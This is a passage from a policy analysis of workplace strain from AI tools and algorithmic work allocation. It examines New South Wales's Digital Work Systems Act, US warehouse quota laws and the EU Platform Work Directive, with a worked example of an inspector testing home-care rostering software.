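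Feeling more productive with an AI tool is poor evidence that it saves effort, or even time. Vella and Blincoe cite a small randomized trial in which developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

### Targets, enthusiasm, novelty and selection

Pressure from employers could explain much of the strain. Axios reports that some companies now require staff to use AI and consider it in performance reviews. In the BCG survey, people who felt that AI had increased what they were accountable for reported 12 percent more mental fatigue, while those whose managers answered their questions about AI reported 15 percent less. But the company Ranganathan and Ye studied didn't require staff to use AI, so formal pressure can't be the whole explanation. Expectations rose there anyway because everyone could see how much their colleagues were doing.

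Many workers took on more because they enjoyed it. Ye noticed that people described momentum and new abilities while they were using AI, but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. Enthusiasm can worsen the checking bottleneck, because starting a task with AI takes one line of text and an eager worker can start more tasks than they have time to check.

The engineers Vella and Blincoe surveyed reported a worse experience after six months, although strain caused by novelty should fade as people learn to use the tools. Novelty could still be a cause, because 82 percent of those who answered both surveys had changed their combination of AI tools in the meantime, so many were still learning something new.

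Selection is harder to rule out. Bedard told Axios that brain fry affected people whom others saw as high performers. Such people may have overloaded themselves before AI arrived, and any survey comparing heavy users with light ones would make strain from their work habits look like an effect of the software. The Microsoft trial avoids this problem, but it tracked time rather than fatigue. A convincing test would give AI agents to some teams at random and measure everyone's workload for several months, including that of the colleagues who review the results.

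### Limiting the queue

Software can easily count the drafts waiting for a person and time how long that person spends on each. Penalizing long queues would be a mistake, though, because the quickest way to shorten a queue is to approve drafts without reading them. Limiting the number of open drafts gives the worker more control, since the tool starts the next one only when the worker has finished with the last. In the complaints example, the worker would finish 40 replies in six hours and leave none waiting.

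One reader of The Work Forward described writing software that slows his AI agent to match his own capacity. The agent had completed about 3,000 tasks for him in a few months, and he noticed he was making poor decisions when reviewing products at 11 at night. This is only one person's account, but it shows that such a limit is practical.

Limiting the queue doesn't make the work less monotonous, because the worker still spends eight minutes of every nine checking and correcting. A firm could also cap that work at 40 minutes an hour. The worker would then finish five replies an hour, two and a half times as many as by hand, with 15 minutes left for other work.

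If the firm still rewarded people for the number of replies they sent, they might rush the checks to send more. An auditor could test for this by putting known errors into a few drafts and counting how many the workers find. Informal checking would be harder to detect. The engineers who helped colleagues at their desks left no record of it in the review software, so the auditor would have to ask them.

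## Legal duties to assess workloads set by algorithms

Employers can usually decide whether outsiders can see how their software assigns work. Washington's inspectors needed a court order to put electronic monitors on Amazon's workers. In February 2026, the Australian state of New South Wales passed a law that requires employers to look for strain caused by such software and to help union officials inspect the software. The law covers "excessive or unreasonable" workloads but sets no numerical limit, so an inspector would have to decide how to measure them.

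### What the New South Wales Act requires

The Digital Work Systems Act amends the state's general workplace safety law. It defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The original bill also listed software, but parliament removed the word over concern that it would cover email, according to *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws* by the law firm Mallesons. The definition is still very broad. Even a spreadsheet formula that shares out shifts is an algorithm, so an employer can't escape the law by arguing that its old scheduling program isn't AI.

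SafeWork NSW's summary, *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, sets out two duties. The first requires a business to ensure that its use of digital work systems doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. The second, in a new section 21A, applies the same requirement specifically to work that such a system allocates. Both duties cover contractors whose work the business directs, but apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable". In Australian safety law, this means weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the available remedies and their cost.

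Section 21A also lists four risks that the business must consider:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

An employer who considers these risks and wrongly decides the workload is fine has complied with this part of the section, but may still have broken the duty to keep workers safe.

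The section would clearly apply to a picker whose screen assigns the next item. It is a weaker fit for an office worker who keeps asking a chatbot for more drafts, because no system allocated that work, but the general duty could still apply to that worker.

The Act also gives new powers to entry permit holders, who are union officials allowed to enter workplaces where they suspect a breach of safety law. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* explains that they could already inspect any work system relevant to the suspected breach, including a digital one. The Act will also let them require "reasonable assistance" from the business, after giving between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. This help matters because someone who has never used a scheduling program may not find the setting that makes its rosters impossible to complete. A business that refuses to help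 faces a fine of up to A$66,770, but it doesn't have to help if doing so would break another law.

### Still waiting to start

The Act received assent on February 18, 2026, but only the provisions on reviewing the law and on preparing guidelines for the inspection power took effect then. SafeWork NSW must publish the guidelines before the rest of the Act can start. It planned two rounds of talks with selected groups, followed by four to six weeks of public consultation on a draft. According to the regulator's page, the remaining provisions, including the duties, will start on a date the government announces, at least a month after the guidelines are published. The guidelines were still in preparation in mid-2026, and by early December it appeared that they had not been published and no start date had been announced.

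The law firm Holding Redlich reads the Act differently and thinks the duties could start before the guidelines. The timing matters because the opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next state election, due in March 2027. They could do so before anyone has tested the duties.

Inspectors can already act on workloads in other ways. Many commentators think the state's existing safety duty covered algorithms all along, according to Mallesons. Since July 2026, employers have also had to follow the state's code of practice on psychosocial hazards or show that they do something at least as protective. These hazards are features of work, such as excessive demands or bullying, that can harm mental health. Inspectors can rely on breaches of the code before anyone suffers a psychological injury, according to Cueto's *Mental health reforms shift risk for NSW businesses*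 (2026). SafeWork NSW has 20 inspectors dedicated to these hazards, and in October it launched its largest operation on psychological safety at work, according to the Hawkesbury Gazette's *SafeWork NSW launches largest workplace psychological safety operation* (2026).

Injured workers now find it harder to claim compensation for psychological harm. They can still claim for excessive work demands, but they must describe specific incidents, with dates and the people involved. An algorithm that makes every shift slightly too full may never cause such an incident, so its logs could be the best evidence a worker has.

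### Business objections and the replies

Businesses object most to the inspection power. In *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, written for the employers' group Business NSW, Greenwood (2026) describes building firms that run everything through one portal. A union official checking workloads in the portal might learn that an expensive concrete pour was due the next morning, or what margin the builder made on wages. Other business groups fear that officials will see emails, payroll records and personnel files.

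State treasurer Daniel Mookhey replied that an inspection must be relevant to the suspected breach and that the guidelines will determine what officials can see. Unions NSW secretary Mark Morey said that businesses using these tools responsibly had "nothing to fear", according to OHS Reps' *NSW passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*. Morey's assurance doesn't answer Greenwood's concern, because even a responsible builder has trade secrets. The guidelines could address most of that concern by letting the business supply an extract of the relevant records instead of giving officials a login.

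In the Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Calls for NSW Government to rethink new digital safety laws for workplaces* (2026), its chair, Celia Antonovsky, raised a different objection, arguing that an unachievable target tires a driver just as much whether a manager or an algorithm set it. She is right about the strain, and a firm might try to avoid a law aimed only at algorithms by having a manager sign off the same target.

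But the two cases differ in what the driver can prove. Pekarek and Healy (2026), academics who support the Act, point out in *Digitisation, not dehumanisation* that workers who suspect an algorithm of overloading them can rarely show it without access to the system. Drivers can ask a manager why a route has 40 stops, but they may have nobody to ask about a program's settings. The program does keep records that a manager might not, which makes its decisions easier to audit once someone has access to the system.

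Unions have also cited survey evidence. In Unions NSW's *AI fails to reduce workloads as unpaid overtime becomes further entrenched* (2026), more than three quarters of workers said AI had not reduced their workload, including one in eight whose unpaid overtime had grown since AI was introduced. The larger figure includes people whose workload stayed the same, so it isn't evidence that AI overloads most workers.

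### Testing a rostering system

Suppose a home-care agency uses software to assign visits to its carers. A shift has 450 paid minutes and each visit takes 25 minutes. The software allows 6 minutes for each trip between clients and books as many visits as will fit, which is 14. Carers complain that they can't keep up.

An inspector could start with exposure data the agency already has. Carers' phones record when each visit begins and ends, and two weeks of these records show that trips actually take 10 minutes on average.

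| Visits per shift | Minutes by the software's estimate | Actual minutes | Actual share of paid time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 428 | 480 | 107% |
| 13 | 397 | 445 | 99% |
| 12 | 366 | 410 | 91% |

The software's plan looks feasible because it underestimates travel time. A carer with 14 visits has to work half an hour unpaid, skip breaks or cut visits short. The agency's records of completed visits would not show this if carers were making up the time themselves.

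The inspector also needs a comparison group, because carers' work might have become harder for other reasons, such as a shortage of staff. The agency has a second branch where human coordinators still write the rosters, and both branches had 12 visits per shift before the software arrived. If the second branch still has 12, the software is the likely cause of the increase. The branches should cover similar areas, because trips between visits are longer in the countryside and a fair roster there would have fewer visits.

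Visit counts don't show how demanding each visit is. Helping someone out of bed for 25 minutes is harder on the back than keeping them company for the same time, so the inspector should also count the visits that involve lifting a client. The inspector can learn how carers experience the whole shift only by asking them.

### The Copenhagen questionnaire

The Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire (COPSOQ), which Danish researchers developed and many countries now use, covers conditions over weeks or months. This makes it better for assessing a roster than NASA-TLX, which rates a single task. COPSOQ has separate scales for the amount of work, its pace, workers' influence over it, its predictability, support from colleagues and other conditions. On the workload scale, for example, workers report how often they fall behind. Each answer scores 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, and a scale's score is the average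 of its answers.

The separate scales matter because rostering software might give carers more notice of their hours but too much to do. A single total could hide that, as it can with NASA-TLX.

The evidence that the questionnaire measures something consistent is fairly good. Its developers tested the third version, published in 2019, on more than 23,000 employees in six countries, and on most scales people's answers to related questions agreed well. Prospective studies in Denmark have also linked some of the scales to later sick leave in official registers. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between two sets of answers, because an unhappy worker may report both a heavy workload and poor health. But the scales differ in how well they predict harm, and none of this evidence establishes a score above which a workload is excessive.

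Suppose the agency had surveyed its carers before it bought the software, and the inspector repeats the survey. Fifty carers at each branch answer each survey.

| Workload score (0 to 100) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch with software | 45 | 62 | +17 |
| Branch with human coordinators | 46 | 51 | +5 |

Subtracting the change at the other branch gives an estimated software effect of 12 points. If individual scores typically differ from the average by about 20 points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 23 points, so the survey alone can't show whether the increase is trivial or large. Carers who want the software gone may also exaggerate in their answers. The phone records are less prone to exaggeration, and they also suggest an increase.

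Many employers will have no earlier survey, so the inspector could compare only the current scores at the two branches, which might have differed all along. System logs usually go back further, which is another reason to treat them as the main evidence and the questionnaire as support.

### Where to set the threshold

The easiest threshold to defend is 100 percent of paid time. An inspector who finds regular shifts above it can call the workload unreasonable without relying on a theory of fatigue, because no one can do the work in the time allowed. The inspector could require the agency to correct the travel estimate, which costs little and so is clearly practicable.

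Once the software uses 10 minutes for each trip, it will book 13 visits and fill 99 percent of the shift, leaving carers five spare minutes in seven and a half hours. A limit of 95 percent would bring this back to 12 visits, or 91 percent of the shift, but it is much harder to prove that 99 percent is excessive and 91 percent is not. An inspector could reasonably investigate shifts in this range when the workload score is 10 points above the comparison branch's. That threshold is also a judgement, though, and the Kent case shows how hard it is to persuade a judge without a numerical standard in law.

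Holding Redlich expects the regulator to begin with softer measures, such as educating businesses and issuing improvement notices that require them to assess the risks and introduce controls. *LSJ*, the journal of the state's law society, predicts that compliance will depend partly on whether a business can explain how its system allocates work in practice, which it calls a shift towards auditing systems. The agency in the example could not have explained this accurately until it compared the planned travel times with the real ones.

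### Warehouse quota laws in the United States

American states have taken a narrower approach. California's AB 701, in force since January 2022, applies to large warehouse employers and defines a quota as a required speed or number of tasks that a worker can be punished for missing. Employers must give each worker a written description of any quota and of the possible penalties. They can't enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. Workers who believe a quota does this can request 90 days of their own speed data. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

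AB 701 sets no maximum speed. An employer could still require the hypothetical picker to handle 300 items an hour, as long as it disclosed the quota and left time for breaks. California has a separate rule on repetitive-motion injuries, but it applies only after at least two people doing identical work have been diagnosed with one within a year. That makes it a late indicator of strain, whereas a written quota is available before anyone gets hurt.

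Disclosure also depends on the employer admitting it has a quota. In June 2024, California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers written quotas at two warehouses. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas and instead compared workers with their peers. A target based on peers is harder to write down than a fixed one because it changes with how fast everyone else works.

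Another provision directs the labor commissioner to consider an investigation where an employer's or site's injury rate is at least 1.5 times the warehousing average. This test shares the weaknesses of injury records and depends heavily on which average the commissioner uses. Amazon employs 79 percent of the workers in warehouses with more than 1,000 employees, so its overall rate could be at most 1 ÷ 0.79, or about 1.27, times that group's average, even if nobody else got hurt. Under that average, individual sites could reach the threshold, but the company as a whole could not. Using an average for the whole industry would reduce this problem.

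It is unclear whether quota laws have reduced injuries. Amazon's US DART rate fell between 2021 and 2024, but most of its sites are outside California, so a similar fall in California would not show that AB 701 worked. A better test would compare warehouses of the same type on either side of a state border, before and after one state passed its law. It would also need data on how fast people worked, because a law that did not change quotas is unlikely to have prevented injuries.

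### The European directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers people who get their work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, but not ordinary warehouse employees. Article 12 requires platforms to evaluate the risks that automated monitoring and decision-making systems pose to workers' safety and health, in particular accidents and psychosocial and ergonomic risks. Platforms must then check that their safeguards are adequate, and must introduce preventive measures. They may not use the systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers.

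The directive therefore names both physical and mental strain, which the New South Wales list of risks covers only indirectly, through "workloads". But "undue pressure" is no easier to measure than an "unreasonable" workload. Article 12 also protects only people the law treats as the platform's employees, so a genuinely self-employed courier may get the same orders from the same app without this protection.

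Workers' representatives get more help than under AB 701. Platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, and the representatives take part and can bring in an expert. Platforms with more than 250 workers in a country have to pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. The expert could run a test like the one at the home-care agency, but two years is a long gap between evaluations when the software may change every week.

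Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law. There will be no reliable count of those that met the deadline until the European Commission has checked the measures they report. States can also formally meet the deadline by copying Article 12 almost word for word, without giving inspectors any method for judging a platform's evaluation.

Australia may eventually get national rules too. A review of the country's model safety laws, published in October 2026, called for a national AI strategy that covers work allocation and intensity, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement from the ACTU, the national union federation. If the model laws come to cover digital work systems, the New South Wales government must review its own Act against them.

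### Fixed limits or open duties

A fixed limit is useful because software can apply it directly. The care agency's program can keep every shift below 95 percent of paid time, but someone would have to choose a number before the program could avoid "unreasonable" workloads. Inspectors can also check a fixed limit easily, and employers know in advance what the law requires.

The disadvantage of a cap on allocated time, as with the limits on pickers, is that it leaves out other sources of strain. The agency's software might comply with the cap but pair the most exhausting clients with the shortest trips. One number also can't suit every job. Allocating 95 percent of paid time may be tolerable for someone who drives between short social visits but dangerous for someone who lifts people all day. An open duty covers both jobs, including strain that nobody thought to measure when parliament wrote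 the law, but each dispute requires experts and perhaps a judge.

New South Wales already has a way to combine a fixed limit with an open duty. Under the rule for its psychosocial code, an employer must follow the code or prove that another approach is at least as safe. If a code set a default limit on allocated time, most firms could program it in, and an unusual firm could justify a different one. The open duty would still apply to harm that the limit didn't prevent. The employer, which holds the data, would have to prove that a faster pace was safe, and the regulator would not have to prove that it was dangerous.

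The default would need better evidence than exists for most jobs. Legislators could begin with limits that need little evidence about injury, such as requiring that the planned work, including breaks, fit into paid time at realistic speeds. Limits on lifts or picks per hour need more care, since a bad limit could make work that injures people look safe.

### The privacy cost of measuring strain

Every test of this kind needs data about workers, and collecting it can add to the strain. The Australian Workers Union described a warehouse where a productivity tool tracked people second by second, including their toilet breaks, and some had panic attacks before going in. Information Age's *AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance of Australian workers* (2026) reports this from a University of Technology Sydney study of workplace surveillance. This is a union's account of one site, but it shows why "excessive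 or unreasonable monitoring" is on the New South Wales list. An employer who fitted everyone with wristbands to assess their workload, which is also on the list, could create this monitoring risk.

Some measures of stress may become unlawful. The state of Victoria has proposed a ban on using biometric data to read workers' emotions, and would let employers collect such data only when no less intrusive method would work. The Platform Work Directive already bars platforms from using automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. A platform must therefore evaluate psychosocial risks without using its app to infer stress from a courier's voice or pulse. Outside researchers could still give couriers a voluntary questionnaire. Skin and heart signals proved hard to interpret in the cobot experiments, so the ban probably excludes little useful information.

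Because the surveys were anonymous, the inspector at the care agency could not match each carer's two sets of answers, which is why the interval was so wide. If the answers had been matched and moderately correlated, the interval would have been about 4 to 20 points instead of 1 to 23. Carers could enter the same private code in both surveys, which would let the inspector match their answers without knowing their names. In a team of five, though, a manager might still guess who had given which answers, so the inspector should publish results only for larger groups.

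Managers already use work records, and a supervisor can use the same scans that show an inspector how fast a picker works to decide whom to discipline. A law could let inspectors use such records to judge the system while forbidding employers to use data collected for that purpose against individuals. The inspection needs only two weeks of visit times with the names removed, and the inspector can delete this data when the case is over.
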